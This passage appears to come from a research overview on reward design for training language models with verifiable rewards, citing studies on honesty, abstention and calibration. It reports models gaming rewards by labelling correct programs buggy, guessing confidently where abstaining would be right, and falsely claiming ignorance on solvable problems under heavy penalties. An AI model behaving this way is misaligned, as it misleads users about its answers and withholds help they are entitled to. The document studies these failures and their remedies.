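Across nine matched pairs of runs below the break-even point, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while every lottery run collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs at that ratio ended at 1% or less.

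The checker rescued these runs because it rewarded only valid lists, which trained the model to write better ones. In the 0.95 runs, the success rate of honest attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the pay ratio to about 1.06. The lottery was as likely to reward bad lists as good ones, so it did not train the model to improve them.

Below the break-even point, attempts also become rarer with each step, so they have to improve before they disappear. At a ratio of 0.93, they improved in time in one of two runs with the checker, and at 0.80 they did so in none.

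Optimization pressure therefore moved toward the higher expected reward. A check mattered because it rewarded skill, which raised the expected reward over time. This agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where noise in a test doesn't change effort at a given pay rate. But the lottery evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model on one kind of puzzle, so it may not hold for larger models or more open-ended tasks.

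### Paying too much, and cutting the pay later

A developer might respond by giving a large reward for proven bugs. At a reward ratio of 3, the two programming models identified 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, but they called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training, because the strong push towards answering "buggy" had spread to programs without bugs. At a ratio of 2, the models still called 79% and 78% of the correct programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov had calculated from the models' gradients that accuracy on correct programs should begin to fall at a ratio of about 2.2.

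One model trained only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25, called every program buggy within 30 steps. Judged only by how many bugs it caught, this run would have looked perfect.

If a developer needs a ratio that is too low for the starting model, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model has improved. They say the reduction is safe when the model's current success rate times r/b is above 1.

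On the three-step logic puzzles, the researchers first rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then set r to 1.39 times b, which made the reward ratio (the success rate times r/b) 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs, the improved model's honesty never fell below 67% and finished at 78% to 82%. The original model, trained with the same rewards from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% honesty and finished at 20% to 47%.

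The logic puzzles don't really need such a schedule, because either answer can come with a proof. A developer can give no reward for unproven claims. In the runs that did this, the models were honest at least 90% of the time. The schedule is more useful for a claim like "this program is correct", which tests can't prove.

### When "I don't know" earns nothing

"I don't know" is also hard to check, because a program can't tell from one response whether the model could have solved the problem. The usual verifiable reward scores an abstention 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Optimization pressure therefore favors answers, which a program can check, over abstentions.

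*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of marking. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know".

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) show the effect by training the same model separately with two rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The second gave 0 for an abstention and was otherwise the same. The table gives average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, which it answered from memory.

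| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Abstaining costs nothing | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The first reward eliminated abstentions, with a net increase of 4.6 points in correct answers and 10.2 points in wrong ones. An accuracy score would show only the increase in correct answers.

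Some questions have no answer, so any guess is wrong. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) gave models math problems that lacked necessary information and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Ordinary training on solvable problems reduced how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply from 30% to 8%.

Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning can also make it leave fewer questions unanswered, even without reinforcement learning. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492, a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63, and a model trained only to imitate another model's reasoning left 76. In *AbstentionBench*,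 Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also found that training for reasoning, by whatever method, made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average.

A model can attempt more questions without its calibration getting worse. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and Tu and colleagues compared it on questions that both models in a pair had attempted. For the Qwen models, the average mismatch hardly changed after reinforcement learning (0.591 and 0.600), and accuracy stayed at about 17%. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. Its mismatch was lower (0.317 compared with 0.496) and its accuracy was higher (34.6% compared with 27.5%), so it answered more questions partly because it was more capable.

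### Setting a price for wrong answers

The most direct remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Adding λ to all three changes none of the comparisons and gives 1 + λ, λ and 0. This is the bug-finding reward again, with abstention as the sure payment, and answering pays better when

probability of being right > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ at 1 the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ at 9 if it is more than 90% likely.

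In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems with several values of the penalty λ. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems, and its correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25%, while correct answers fell only to 87.6%. Telling a model about the penalty without training on it had little effect. Eleven leading models from 2025 typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties.

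A large penalty can also make a model falsely claim ignorance. In Bottman and Oblomkov's school mathematics runs, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it still answered 94% of them, because its accuracy rose past the new threshold within 40 steps.

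Different users need different confidence thresholds, so He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow a target stated in the prompt. They attribute the failure of an earlier attempt by other researchers to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which removes the effect of a penalty's size, just as it can remove the effect of a reward's weight. If four responses are wrong and four abstain, their advantages are −1 and +1 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 or 9. Without the division, they are −0.5 and +0.5 for the smaller penalty and −4.5 and +4.5 for the larger one.

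Such large updates can make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore gradually shrink all the rewards for strict targets. For a 90% target, the rewards for correct and wrong answers go from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9, which leaves the break-even point at 90%.

When the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate went from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. It lost little ability, scoring 57.4% when it had to answer every question, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. But penalizing mistakes helps only as far as the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The 81% was still short of the target, and on one difficult set of factual questions, accuracy missed the target by an average of 38 percentage points, almost the same as after ordinary training.

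### Making part of the claim checkable

Developers can also ask for a claim that a program can score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence and subtract a Brier score from the reward for correctness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average if its stated confidence is 70% and 0.30 if it is 100%. The average penalty is lowest when stated confidence matches accuracy. They report that this method improves both accuracy and calibration.

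Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" only on those. The share of unanswerable mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognized rose from 8% to 85%, while its accuracy on solvable school problems fell from 90% to 85%. The share of unanswerable factual questions it recognized rose from 9% to 99%. The model may also have started refusing factual questions it could have answered, which the tests would not have detected because all their solvable questions were mathematical.

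*Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) discourages empty refusals by rewarding the model for explaining what is missing. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a verifier adds 0.7 if the explanation is right. On an answerable question, "I don't know" earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0. This reward teaches a model to detect faulty questions, but when the question is sound and the model is unsure of the answer, guessing still scores higher than admitting uncertainty.
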